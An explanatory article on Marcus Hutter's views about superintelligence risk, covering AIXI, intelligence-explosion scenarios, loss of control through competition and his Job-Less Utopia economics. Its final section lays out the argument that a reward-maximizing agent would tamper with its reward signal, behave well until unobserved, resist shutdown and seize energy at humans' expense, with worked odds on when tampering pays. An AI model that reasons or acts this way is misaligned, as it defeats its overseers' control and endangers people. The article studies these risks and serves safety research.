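# Marcus Hutter's views on the risk from superintelligent AI, 2012 to 2026

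## Marcus Hutter and the AIXI model

Marcus Hutter is a computer scientist, trained as a physicist, who devised AIXI, a mathematical definition of a maximally intelligent agent. An agent here is a system that repeatedly receives observations and chooses actions. Because AIXI describes the extreme case, it has become a reference point in arguments about artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far beyond human level. Since at least 2012, Hutter has written and spoken about whether ASI will come, whether it is dangerous, and what mathematics can do about it.

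He took his doctorate in physics in Munich and in 2000 began working on the theory at IDSIA, an AI research institute near Lugano in Switzerland. He later held posts in Australia at the research organisation NICTA and the Australian National University (ANU), where he is still an honorary professor. According to the *HomePage of Marcus Hutter*, he moved to the AI company DeepMind in London in 2019. His first book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005), sets out AIXI for specialists. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) covers the same material for students and adds twenty years of later results. *Job-Less Utopia* (2026), about the economy after human-level AI, is his first book for general readers. He is also research director of AIXI Labs, a small London non-profit for AI safety research.

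### How AIXI chooses an action

In each cycle the agent acts, and the environment then returns an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. The agent's only aim is to maximize the sum of these rewards. Computer scientists call this arrangement reinforcement learning. Rewards can be rare. In chess, for example, the agent might receive +1 for winning a game, −1 for losing it, and 0 the rest of the time.

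If the agent knew the probabilities governing its environment, as a backgammon player knows the dice, standard decision theory would give the best action. Usually it does not know them, so AIXI uses a method of prediction that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. The method treats every possible computer program that takes the agent's actions as input and produces observations and rewards as output as a hypothesis about the environment. AIXI learns by discarding each program when its output first fails to match what the agent has seen. A remaining program that is ℓ bits long gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, traces the scheme to Epicurus's advice to discard no hypothesis that fits and Ockham's preference for the simplest one.

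Suppose that only two programs still fit the history, one of 10 bits and one of 12. Their weights are 1/1024 and 1/4096, a ratio of 4 to 1, so the shorter program is 80% likely and the longer one 20%. The agent can pull one of two levers each cycle. The left lever gives a reward of 1 under both programs. The right lever, which the agent has never pulled, gives 0 if the 10-bit program is correct and 3 if the 12-bit program is. With one cycle left, the agent should pull left, since a certain 1 is better than an expected 0.6. With ten cycles left, it should pull right first. Pulling left every time yields 10. Pulling right once reveals which program is correct, and the agent can then stay with the better lever, for an expected total of 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 30 = 13.2. The agent explores without being told to, because it weighs hypotheses and plans ahead, which is what Hutter meant when he said in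 a February 2020 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Marcus Hutter*, that exploration is "baked in".

AIXI does the same calculation with all programs and all possible futures at once. Hutter's one-line version is:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

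- *k* is the current cycle and *m* the last one, the end of the agent's life.
- *a*, *o* and *r* are an action, an observation and a reward, and the subscript gives the cycle.
- *q* is a program, and ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits.
- *U* is a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. *U*(*q*, *a*₁..*a*ₘ) is what comes out when it runs *q* on the agent's actions.
- The sum on the far right adds up the weights of all programs that reproduce a given history, including the imagined part still to come.
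- The square bracket holds the total reward from now until the end.
- Each remaining Σ averages over what the environment might do next, and each "max" picks the agent's best reply. They alternate because the agent and the environment take turns.
- "arg max" returns the action that achieves the maximum, where "max" returns its value.

AIXI looks ahead in much the same way as a chess program, except that it plans for the average case, while a chess program plans for the opponent's move that would be worst for it.

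Hutter pointed out on the Lex Fridman Podcast that if the lifetime *m* is infinite, an agent earning a reward of 0.1 per cycle and one earning 1 both collect an infinite total, and an immortal agent can put off work indefinitely and lose nothing. Discounting future rewards at a constant rate solves this but gives the agent a fixed planning span, and for any fixed span there is a task that needs a longer one. Hutter prefers a discount under which the agent looks ahead roughly as far as it has already lived.

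### A measure of intelligence

Shane Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned the same ingredients into a yardstick. Legg later co-founded DeepMind. They collected definitions from psychologists and boiled them down to one sentence: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In symbols:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

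Here π is the agent, and *E* is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V* is the total reward agent π can expect in environment μ. *K*(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, is the length of the shortest program that describes it. The score Υ is therefore an average of the agent's performance across all these environments, weighted toward the simpler ones.

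Deep Blue, IBM's championship chess computer, scores very low on the measure because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and the machine can do nothing in the others. A crude learner that keeps a table of which action brought reward after which observation scores higher. The measure also favors good decisions over lucky ones. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who offers a player \$10 notes one at a time and, unknown to the player, will shoot anyone who accepts the thirteenth. Accepting it is still the intelligent choice, given what the player knows.

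Υ is the reward an agent can expect if its environment is drawn at random with those weights. AIXI gets the highest possible score because it is defined as the agent that maximizes expected reward under such weights. Legg and Hutter say they derived Υ from an earlier ranking that Hutter had built to mirror AIXI's equations. AIXI's top score is therefore not independent evidence that the measure captures intelligence. The case for the measure rests on the informal definition and on whether the weights are reasonable.

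*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and performance across many environments, but criticises the appeal to Occam's razor behind the weights. Hutter defended the razor in 2020 by arguing that simple models have predicted well so far, and that if one assumes the world is simple, one can prove that favouring simple hypotheses is the best policy. He granted that part of this reasoning is "a little bit self referential".

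Hutter himself raised a more damaging objection, with Leike, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). Program length depends on the choice of universal machine *U*, much as the length of a text depends on the language. The choice hardly matters for pure prediction, because the data arrive whatever the predictor does and eventually outweigh the difference. But an agent partly chooses its own data. If its starting weights make a harmless action look ruinous, it may never try the action and so never learn that it is harmless. Leike and Hutter showed that an unlucky or malicious choice of *U* can make AIXI misbehave drastically, and concluded that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". They still allow that AIXI may serve as a gold standard, but only a relative one. This is hard to reconcile with the phrase "parameter-free theory", which appeared again in the abstract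 of a talk Hutter gave at the Adelaide institute AIML (2025).

### What the model leaves out

No computer can run AIXI. Hutter (2003) called this the model's major drawback in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. To find the shortest program that produces some data, one could run all programs side by side and note which reproduce it. But a shorter program might still be running, and no general method can tell whether it will ever finish with the right output. The planning half of the model is computable but impractical, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of cycles the agent looks ahead.

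In 2012 Hutter described AIXI as "limit-computable", meaning that a machine could keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right action, but with no way to detect that it had settled. Leike and Hutter later proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) that AIXI is not limit-computable, although a version that comes within any chosen small margin of the best expected reward is. Cruder approximations can be run in practice. MC-AIXI-CTW, for example, replaces the set of all programs with a data-compression method, and exhaustive planning with random sampling. It learned tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker and Pacman without being given the rules. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes algorithms that approximate AIXI as still impractical, but treats them as a sign that the Legg-Hutter score can in principle rise continuously with more computing power and data.

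Some critics consider AIXI's incomputability a fatal flaw because they define intelligence as doing well with limited resources. Asked about this on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2020, Hutter answered that "an intelligence notion which ignores computational limits is extremely useful". He said a notion that included those limits would be even more useful, but nobody had produced one that was even halfway satisfactory. He drew a comparison with physics, where theories keep getting harder to compute and no one counts that against them, and wondered whether AI researchers would worry less about computation if their field were part of a philosophy department.

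The comparison with physics is limited because a planet does not have to solve equations in order to move, whereas an agent must work out its action before taking it. Hutter conceded in the same conversation that AIXI needs infinite time to produce one action, while the world keeps changing. He mostly uses the model more modestly, to define the best conceivable choice so that engineers can measure their shortcuts against it. It cannot be used to predict how close a real machine will get to that standard, or how fast.

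The model also does not specify who sets the reward or what it is for. The agent receives the reward from the environment as part of what it perceives. Legg and Hutter present this as a strength, since a designer can express any goal through the single aim of getting more reward. But someone has to make the reward match the goal. In 2020, Hutter gave the example of a lift controller. If it is penalized for the time people spend waiting at the doors, it picks everybody up and never lets them out. If it is also penalized for the time they spend inside, it stops serving the top floor because the trip is not worth it.

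AIXI is also separate from its environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is running him. Nothing that happens in the environment can change the way AIXI chooses actions, whereas a real machine runs on hardware that other things can damage or alter.

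The obvious remedy is an agent that predicts its own actions with the same machinery it uses for everything else, an idea Hutter had mentioned in passing in 2020. Wyeth and Hutter tested it in one of the easiest possible environments, where the reward simply repeats the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, the agent never learns even this rule. The failure depends on an adversary choosing the actions, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether the agent would ever choose them itself. Correcting the probabilities so that they add up to one restores learning in every deterministic environment. They think more highly of a different design, reflective AIXI, in which the agent belongs to the same class of machines as the environments it reasons about, although this design also assumes unlimited computation.

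### Evidence for what Hutter himself thinks

Hutter wrote much of his work with others, so the texts he wrote alone are the best evidence of his own views. His two pieces from 2012, the overview of AIXI's first decade and the essay "Can Intelligence Explode?", contain many first-person judgements. These can become outdated, as the claim about limit-computability did. Some passages also raise a possibility without endorsing it. In the overview, for example, Hutter asks whether a super-rational intelligence would be benign to humans or would kill or enslave them, but he lists this as a question he hopes the theory can settle.

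*Job-Less Utopia* names Hutter as its only author but requires more care as a source for his views. In a passage quoted in a review of the book, he thanks the AI model Claude as "the most diligent editor I could have hoped for" and adds that no text went in without his review, revision and approval. The reviewer thinks Claude did far more than edit and treats it as the author. The book's positions can fairly be attributed to Hutter, since he approved them, but the exact wording may not be his, so an argument based on how a particular sentence is hedged would be weak.

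In interviews, the words are certainly Hutter's, but he is improvising. Interviews are useful for seeing what he emphasises and for finding positions he never wrote down. In a technical conversation for Cartesian Cafe's *Marcus Hutter* (2024), he remarked that ASI (artificial superintelligence) would be a better label for AIXI than AGI (artificial general intelligence), the usual name for AI at roughly human level. His prepared talks can reveal less than their setting suggests. In November 2025 he lectured at the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, 'Mathematical Science of AI Safety'* (2025), but the abstract, which he also used in Adelaide that month, does not mention safety.

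Everyone who signs a paper is committed to its theorems, so the 2015 results count as Hutter's regardless of who had the idea. A co-authored forecast or warning is weaker evidence of his own views, because co-authors bargain over wording and the first author, frequently a younger researcher, often sets the tone. Even the 2024 textbook, which lists Hutter first and discusses in its closing chapter whether superintelligence is inevitable, is joint work with two of his doctoral students, according to the LessWrong post *new intro textbook on aixi*.

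The starkest warning Hutter has co-authored is a 2022 paper, written with Michael Cohen and other researchers at Oxford, about advanced agents that intervene in their own reward. The press reported it as a DeepMind researcher's prediction that AI would eliminate humanity. DeepMind told Vice, in *DeepMind Says It Had Nothing to Do With Research Paper*, that it had no part in the work and that Hutter had contributed only in his university role, so the paper is not evidence of the company's position. It does show that Hutter was willing to put his name to the argument, but not how likely he thought the outcome was.

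## Whether and when superintelligence arrives, and what it does to society

Hutter's fullest account of how superintelligence might arrive, and what would follow, is his single-author essay *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). It was one of a set of replies in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* to the philosopher David Chalmers's analysis of the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which technical progress accelerates beyond all limits. Hutter agreed with almost everything Chalmers had written and took up a question Chalmers had left open, which was what it would mean for intelligence to explode, as opposed to computing speed.

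As a concrete case, Hutter imagines a society of software agents in a simulated world. The agents, which may have started as scanned human minds, are smart enough to build a smarter next generation. Ordinary humans watch from outside.

### Speed and intelligence

The argument for a singularity that Hutter found most compelling is that AIs would keep speeding up the research that makes them faster. Solomonoff, whose method of prediction AIXI uses, made this argument in 1985, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later condensed it. If computing speed doubles every two years and AIs as capable as humans then take over the research, they would need two years for the next doubling. They would then think twice as fast, so the doubling after that would take one year, the next six months, and so on. The times add up to 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, at which point speed would be infinite.

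Hutter does not expect computing power to become literally infinite, because physics limits how much computing a given amount of matter can do. But today's machines are so far below that limit that he would count turning the planet into ideal computers as a reasonable approximation of infinity. He also allows that engineering problems could stop the process much earlier. That could easily happen, since the time between doublings keeps shrinking only if thinking is the sole bottleneck. If every doubling also needs a new factory that takes a year to build, each doubling takes at least a year, and growth is only exponential.

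Speeding up a simulated world does not by itself make its inhabitants smarter. If they and their world speed up by the same factor, they notice nothing, except that the real world, if they can see it, seems to slow down. If only the agent speeds up, it has longer to think about each observation, and its decisions should improve. If only its surroundings speed up, it gets more information per decision but has less time to process it. Hutter suspects that the gains from extra thinking time and extra information both eventually run out. He points out that humans are more intelligent than dogs and not just faster. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), which he wrote with Tom Everitt and Gary Lea, includes a similar argument from the computer scientist Toby Walsh that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks.

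Adding more agents would not necessarily increase intelligence either. Hutter sees no clear link between the number of individuals involved in a decision and how intelligent the decision is, although an ant colony seems cleverer than an ant. He also finds an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware implausible, even if the algorithms improve. He gives no argument for this, and it is a large claim because in the most popular version of the explosion an AI keeps designing better AI.

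### A ceiling on intelligence

AIXI has the highest possible score on the intelligence measure that Legg and Hutter proposed. Intelligence therefore has a maximum, which appears to rule out an intelligence explosion. Hutter works through two games to test whether it does.

Tic-tac-toe has a perfect strategy that is easy to learn, and extra computing power can't improve a player who knows it. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end of the game, but that search would take far too long. Chess programs can therefore keep improving without reaching perfect play.

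If perfect chess scores 1 and the best program at time *t* scores *t*, the score climbs steadily to 1 without exploding. The same programs can also be scored by 1/(1 − *I*), where *I* is the original score. Then 0.9 becomes 10, 0.99 becomes 100, and 0.999 becomes 1,000. The new score goes to infinity as play approaches perfection, even though the programs make the same moves as before. Hutter finds the original scale more natural for chess, so he would not call this a real explosion.

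Hutter is less sure about the real world, which is far richer than chess. Near the maximum score, a tiny advantage might decide which agent survives, as a split second decides a race, and the maximum would then not limit the consequences. He calls the comparison to a race "an admittedly weak analogy".

How far humans are below the upper limit on intelligence matters more to people. If humans were already close to it, machines with enormous computing power would be more intelligent than humans but still comprehensible. Hutter doubts that humans are near-optimal, "but cannot rule it out either". He sees no good argument for placing humans near the top, and extrapolates from worms to dogs to humans to something well beyond. In 2015, he and Leike showed that the intelligence score depends on the choice of universal machine, so the distance between humans and AIXI depends on that choice too.

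### What happens to the people outside

Hutter distinguishes two ways for the computing power of the simulated society to grow. In an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter is turned into increasingly efficient computers. In an outward explosion, more and more matter is turned into computers of fixed efficiency.

The inward version is strange for onlookers but not obviously dangerous. Machines build better machines from blueprints supplied by the software agents, and humans soon play no useful part. For a while people can record what the agents do and study it in slow motion, though they fall further behind. The agents might slow down to talk to them, but a human brain can absorb only so much. Eventually the process may not look like a society at all. Hutter argues from information theory that efficient agents have reasons to compress their data, and perfectly compressed data look like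 random noise. He compares the result to a black hole watched from a safe distance.

In Hutter's account of an outward explosion, humans compete for resources with a growing computer world that is more intelligent than they are, and probably can only flee. The expansion eventually overtakes them, "ending or converting the outsiders' existence", where converting means making them part of the software world. An inward explosion can also absorb people, but more gradually, if they extend their brains with technology until the biological part is no longer needed.

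Hutter writes that the current growth in computing is both inward and outward, and that the future balance depends on external constraints. But his account of competition, described below, suggests that the balance will shift outward. The inward explosion stops once computers are as efficient as physics allows, but he expects the agents to want more computing power however much they have, and by then they can get it only by using more matter.

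The economist Robin Hanson, who had also replied to Chalmers, considered Hutter's reply the best apart from his own and called him "relatively savvy on social issues". In *Hutter on Singularity*, Hanson objected to two points. First, when farmers outpaced foragers, and industry outpaced farming, outsiders found the changes harder and harder to follow, but there was no sharp boundary past which they could understand nothing. Second, a faster economy does not always take over the land quickly. Farmers displaced foragers fast because farming needs land, whereas farming has survived many doublings of the industrial economy. If the new economy does not depend much on land, Hanson saw no reason to expect it to displace older uses of land soon.

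This is a good objection to the idea that displacement is automatic, but how reassuring it is depends on how long the economy takes to double. Hutter cites an earlier estimate by Hanson that the industrial economy doubles about every fifteen years, and that an economy run by superhuman intelligences might double every month or even every week. Farming has lasted through roughly seventeen industrial doublings so far, which would take less than a year and a half at one doubling a month.

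### "Ultimately we will lose control"

In Hutter's view, designers will set a superintelligence's goals at first and may try out many different ones, "but ultimately we will lose control". The AIs will build further AIs, and those will compete for limited computing resources. Agents that want resources will tend to get more of them than agents with other goals, so they will spread while the others die out. Before long, the society will consist mainly of agents whose goal is to compete for resources. They will limit their hostility only where restraint serves their interests, in the way that economic competition has replaced most wars because modern weapons make war a loss for both sides. Hutter expects such a world to be "neither heaven nor hell" for its inhabitants.

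Even if no designer were malicious and every first-generation AI had exactly the goals its makers intended, selection would still favour the ones that grab resources. The argument does require many agents with different goals. If a few designs dominated early and copied their goals exactly, there would be little variation to select from. Hutter himself mentions other exceptions, including a single agent, or a society that gives up privacy and much individual freedom under a powerful world government. He then considers only worlds shaped by competition, which he calls the default, but offers little evidence that they are more likely.

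Hutter also uses economics to predict that people will value life less. Copying a software person would cost almost nothing, and people value cheap things less, as happened with physical labour when machines became cheap. Someone with a backup from yesterday who died in a dangerous sport would lose only one day. Hutter expects this change well before any singularity, and writes that it may become ethically acceptable to freeze, duplicate, modify or kill AIs if they are abundant or have backups.

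The backup argument is somewhat convincing, because a restored agent loses little. The argument from abundance is weaker, since the fact that a life is easy to replace may explain why people stop caring about it but doesn't show that they are right to. Hutter makes this argument even though he says in the same essay that he believes any sufficiently high intelligence is conscious. By 2020 he was more guarded, saying on the Lex Fridman Podcast that people will attribute consciousness to machines that behave the right way, but that behaviour cannot settle whether they have it. He also lists on his homepage a 2026 book by fourteen authors on assessing AI consciousness.

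Hutter does not say in the essay whether any of these futures would be good. He writes that he has considered only what is plausible, because it is unclear how much choice people have if evolutionary forces cannot be beaten, and because what counts as desirable is subjective. He asks whether some values could be universal, such as diversity or the long-term survival of at least one conscious species that appreciates the universe around it, but leaves the question as beyond the essay's scope. The species in the last example need not be human, but he only asks whether its survival could be a universal value, so the example does not show that he is indifferent to human extinction.

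### Whether anyone could stop it

Chalmers had listed things that might prevent a singularity, including disasters, active prevention and disinclination (those able to bring it about choose not to). Hutter agreed that disinclination was the most likely of these, though still not very likely.

Hutter considered it politically very difficult, "but not impossible", to resist technology or market forces, and pointed to the slow progress of climate talks. He thought preventing AGI research would be about as hard, and preventing faster computers harder still. He said it might already be too late, and compared humanity to a spaceship near a black hole that might escape in principle but is doomed in practice because its engines are too weak. He based these judgements on analogies, and did not discuss how a ban might work, who would enforce it, or whether he would want one.

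### Timelines

Hutter rarely gives dates. In 2012 he attributed the renewed optimism about AI to the belief that a single computer would match the raw computing power of a human brain within 20 to 30 years (2032 to 2042), and that software would not lag far behind. The forecast assumes that the brain performs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per second and that computing power keeps doubling every eighteen months, which would multiply it roughly ten thousand times over 20 years and a million times over 30.

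He did not dispute the belief, but he gave a reason for doubting it. If progress in AI has come mainly from faster hardware, if speed is not intelligence, and if humans are truly intelligent ("a lot of ifs", as he put it), then AGI may still be far off. His own, less specific prediction was that this century may see a technological explosion that deserves to be called a singularity.

The *AGI Safety Literature Review*, by Everitt, Lea and Hutter, is somewhat firmer. It says that AGI arriving within the next few decades and quickly overtaking humans "seems like a distinct possibility", though a co-authored forecast may not match Hutter's own view exactly. In the 2020 interview Hutter gave no year or probability. He said that general intelligence is possible and that AI was already there "on a small scale", with programs that could play Go or recognise speech, but that no system yet handled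 a wide range of environments. He expected researchers to solve the technical problems at some point, and the resulting system to behave intelligently and then superintelligently. On his homepage, Hutter says he is drawn to fundamental problems with a chance of being solved in his expected lifespan, and names AI as one of them.

Hutter's most specific forecast dates from 2026 and is available second-hand, in *Die letzte Stellenanzeige* (Bretschneider, 2026), a 9 October editorial in the Austrian trade paper medianet that summarises his interview with the YouTube channel of Everlast AI. According to Bretschneider, Hutter said that AI could technically replace practically all traditional office jobs in two to five years, and that physical work might take five to ten years longer because robotics moves more slowly. Counting from 2026, that is 2028 to 2031 for office work and 2033 to 2041 for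 physical work. The forecast is about what machines will be able to do, and employers may be slower to use them. It also does not predict superintelligence, since a machine can do an accountant's job without being far beyond human level.

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports the forecasts that Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil gave in a podcast episode of 27 November. Kokotajlo thinks it more than 50% likely that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Erdil puts the chance at around 20%. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, near the late end of Hutter's range for physical work. Hutter's dates are therefore not extreme by the standards of late 2026, although he gives no probabilities for them and the three men are forecasting slightly different things.

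### *Job-Less Utopia*

In 2012 Hutter remarked that governments would stop paying his salary once a digital version of him could do the same research essentially for free. In the 2026 book he extends this to everyone, saying that AGI and robots will "eventually permanently decouple economic productivity from human labor" and that new jobs will not replace the old ones as they did in the past. He says output will still rise, so the problem becomes how to share it.

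His solution is to tax the output and pay everyone a guaranteed income. The forum thread *Job-Less Utopia Macroeconomics in the Age of AGI by Marcus Hutter* quotes the book's Amazon description, which gives the main components. Several taxes would fund the income, and the transition would run in three phases, with laws passed in advance that take effect as automation reaches set levels. A "bullshit tax" would discourage employers from keeping people in pointless jobs. Hutter also proposes shorter patents and compulsory licences, because under present law the owners of AI systems could own most new inventions. He expects functioning democracies to correct themselves, because displaced workers would become a majority and vote for redistribution.

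Bretschneider finds the economics plausible enough but finds it hard to believe that the wealth would be shared. Fernando Borretti, the reviewer who treats Claude as the author of *Job-Less Utopia*, goes further. He accepts that a rich automated economy could support everyone, but asks why it would. He argues that people who are economically useless, disarmed and under constant surveillance cannot make the state listen to them, whatever the constitution says.

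Hutter concedes much of this in the book. Workers gained political power partly because they could strike, and under full automation a strike is "merely self-imposed privation". A guaranteed income restores people's livelihood but gives them no say over production. He replies that the population could still revolt, which gives rulers a reason to keep democracy. He calls this perhaps the only good argument for a right to own firearms, but adds that the deterrent erodes rapidly once a regime has autonomous weapons and no longer depends on soldiers who might sympathise with the crowd. He also argues that democracies have survived shocks of comparable size, and that reforms such as direct democracy or choosing officials by lot would make it harder for a small elite to take over.

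Hutter and Borretti also disagree about the "resource curse", the theory that governments funded by oil or minerals can ignore their citizens because they do not need to tax them. Hutter replies that the United States funded itself mainly through tariffs for 150 years and stayed democratic, and that citizens have had other sources of leverage, such as their labour, military service and numbers. Borretti objects that tariffs taxed an economy made up of human work, and that the book itself assumes citizens will lose the leverage they get from their labour. Both objections are correct, and oil revenue is a much closer parallel to the output of an automated economy than tariffs are.

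Hutter's case holds only for the transition, when displaced workers still have votes and governments still rely on human soldiers and officials. Laws passed then could take effect later without a new political fight, which is the best reason to write the automation triggers in advance. But a government that no longer needs its citizens can also repeal those laws, and if Hutter's forecast for office work is right, the transition has nearly begun.

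The plan also depends on people keeping control of the machines. Taxing automated output requires a government that the machines obey, and even in the warning about autonomous weapons, the weapons follow the regime's orders. The thirteen theses in the Amazon description cover economics, employment, welfare, democracy, meaning and geopolitics. None of them concerns humans losing control of AI, which in 2012 Hutter expected to happen eventually.

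## Why a reward-maximizing agent would take control of its reward

In 2012 Hutter expected people to lose control of AI because the AIs that grabbed resources would displace the rest. That argument depends on many agents competing over many generations. In 2022 he co-authored a different argument, which requires only a single agent that is very good at maximizing reward. This later argument contradicts an answer he gave in 2012.

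### The short answers of 2012

In "Can Intelligence Explode?", Hutter argued that competition would push agents ever closer to AIXI, so researchers could learn about a society near the singularity by studying AIXI. He listed questions about how AIXI would behave and briefly answered several. He thought it would probably listen to a teacher and copy itself if it believed the copies would serve its goals. It would probably kill itself if it had been raised to believe it would go to heaven, meaning maximal reward forever, but probably not if it expected hell. He left open whether AIXI would be friendly or a psychopath, and wrote that most such questions were still unsettled.

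Hutter thought AIXI would "likely" not take drugs, by which he meant hacking its own reward system, because it would die and its total reward would be small. But he answered "likely yes" to whether it would manipulate or threaten its teachers to get more reward.

These answers are hard to reconcile. A teacher who hands out rewards is part of the process that delivers them, so threatening the teacher is a way of taking control of the reward. On Hutter's reasoning, threatening the teacher differs from taking the drugs in that it doesn't kill the agent.

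Suppose an agent earns a reward of 0.6 per step for honest work and has 10,000 steps left, for a total of 6,000. If it hacks its reward up to the maximum of 1 but breaks down after 100 steps, it collects only 100, and Hutter's "no" is correct. If it can hack its reward and keep itself running, it collects 10,000. A false signal need not damage the agent. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* compares such an agent to a heroin addict, but points out that the agent's thinking would stay as sharp as before. Once the agent can protect itself, the concern for long-term reward that made Hutter answer "no" therefore supports "yes".

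By 2019 he had co-written a paper that gave the opposite answer. According to *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, AIXI would eventually resort to "reward hijacking".

### The box and the camera

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne set out the argument in full in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). In many stories about misbehaving AI, the designer rewards the wrong thing, as with Hutter's lift controller that never let anyone out. They rule out that mistake by imagining a magic box that always correctly displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the box, and a program reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward.

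The agent has to work out what its reward depends on, and two hypotheses fit everything it has seen:

- **The world hypothesis:** the reward equals the number on the box, so the way to get more is to improve the world.
- **The signal hypothesis:** the reward equals the number the camera sees, so the way to get more is to control what the camera sees.

Cohen calls these the distal and the proximal model. Past data cannot favour either, because the two numbers have always matched. But the agent can make them differ by holding a piece of paper with another number on it in front of the camera. Its reward will then match the number on the paper, because the reward is determined by what the camera sees. This refutes the distal model, and the agent then focuses on the camera.

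According to the abstract, the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". It only ever receives messages, so no observation can show that its goal is what the messages refer to rather than the messages themselves.

Designers might try to teach the agent that the number on the piece of paper doesn't count, for example by pressing a button to mark the reward as invalid whenever the paper covers the camera. But the agent can change the signal hypothesis to "the number the camera sees while nobody presses the button", which still fits all the data. Cohen, the article's first author, thinks that enough such complications might make the signal hypothesis too cumbersome for the agent to take seriously, and would like to see research on this.

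### When the test is worth it

Suppose the agent that earns 0.6 per step has 10,000 steps left and gives the signal hypothesis a credence of only 10%. By holding up a paper marked "1" for one step, it loses at most that step's reward, 0.6. If the signal hypothesis is correct, the agent can collect 1 instead of 0.6 on each remaining step, a gain of 0.4 × 10,000 = 4,000. A 10% chance of that gain has an expected value of 400, so the agent should run the test even though it thinks the test will probably fail.

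It should do so at much lower credences too, because the expected gain exceeds 0.6 whenever the credence is above roughly 1 in 6,700. AIXI halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit of program length, so it would ignore the signal hypothesis only if that hypothesis were at least about 13 bits longer than the world hypothesis. Each doubling of the agent's remaining life raises that threshold by one bit.

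The result changes if the agent has little time left or if people are watching. With ten steps to go, the expected gain is 0.4, so a test that loses the full 0.6 isn't worth running. With 10,000 steps to go but a 10% chance that people notice the test and switch the agent off, the expected loss is at least 600, more than the expected gain of 400.

### The six assumptions

The paper rests on six assumptions, which Cohen explained one by one in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. In substance they are:

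1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including where its reward comes from, at least as well as a human would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It does not start with an overwhelming bias toward the world hypothesis.
4. Testing the hypotheses costs it little.
5. If the agent has a rich enough choice of actions, some way of taking over the world probably exists.
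6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one at any game it is possible to win.

The first four lead to reward intervention, and the last two turn it into a catastrophe.

Cohen doesn't treat any of the assumptions as certain. He defends the one about hypotheses with the example of an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, fifty rounds each. To do well, it must spend the early rounds of each game working out what earns points, which an agent built for one narrow task might never need to do. He has designed an agent that violates the assumption about rational planning, but he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it.

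The assumption about bias fails for a chess program. "I get reward when I win" is a far simpler hypothesis than one that includes a planet Earth and a computer on it that scores the game. The program could hardly test the more complicated hypothesis, since it can only move pieces. But an agent that works in the real world already needs a detailed model of computers and cameras, so the signal hypothesis adds little complexity.

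### From the camera to the food supply

An agent that only tapes a number over its camera will not keep its reward for long, because people will notice and switch it off. In the example, the tape yields a reward of 10,000 if nobody interferes and almost nothing if somebody interferes at once, compared with 6,000 for honest work. The tape is therefore the better choice only if the chance of interference is below 40%. Cohen agrees that anything short of taking over the world would be a poor plan for such an agent. This is a problem for anyone hoping to learn from weaker systems, because an agent that would seize its reward if it could get away with it has good reason to behave until then.

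An agent that can take control of its reward without being stopped also has to protect that reward from then on. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article Hutter co-wrote for general readers, lists asteroids, cosmic rays and "meddling humans" among the threats to the camera. More energy can always reduce these risks a little further. Cohen gives the example of an agent that is already all but certain of maximal reward for the next million years, but can use more energy to cut the remaining risk from one in a million to one in ten million. People would consider what else they could do with the energy, but the agent has no other use for it. Humans need some of that energy to grow food, so they and the agent compete for it.

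This is the least secure part of the argument. When the interviewers asked why the agent wouldn't simply rewrite its own code, Cohen replied that an agent almost certain of maximal reward should avoid doing things nobody has done before, because something might go wrong. Seizing the world's energy supply would also be new and risky, so the agent would have to judge whether attacking people is more dangerous to it than leaving them alone. Assuming that it would win makes attacking look safer, but doesn't show that taking the last joule is worth any risk.

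Cohen doubts that other AIs could protect people. If they also want reward, the most advanced agent can offer to secure maximal reward for all of them, and the others have no reason to refuse. Two equally strong agents could share comet defences. Humans lose out both here, where the AIs have good reason to cooperate, and in Hutter's 2012 scenario, where they keep fighting one another for resources.

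### What Hutter signed and what Cohen said

The paper concludes that, if its assumptions hold, an advanced agent would probably intervene in the information about its goal, "with catastrophic consequences", as quoted in Futurism's *We're Doomed*. IFLScience's *Google DeepMind Scientist's Paper Finds AI Existential Catastrophe Not Just Possible* quotes another passage, in which the agent protects its reward by removing anyone who might threaten it and using "all available energy" to keep its computer safe.

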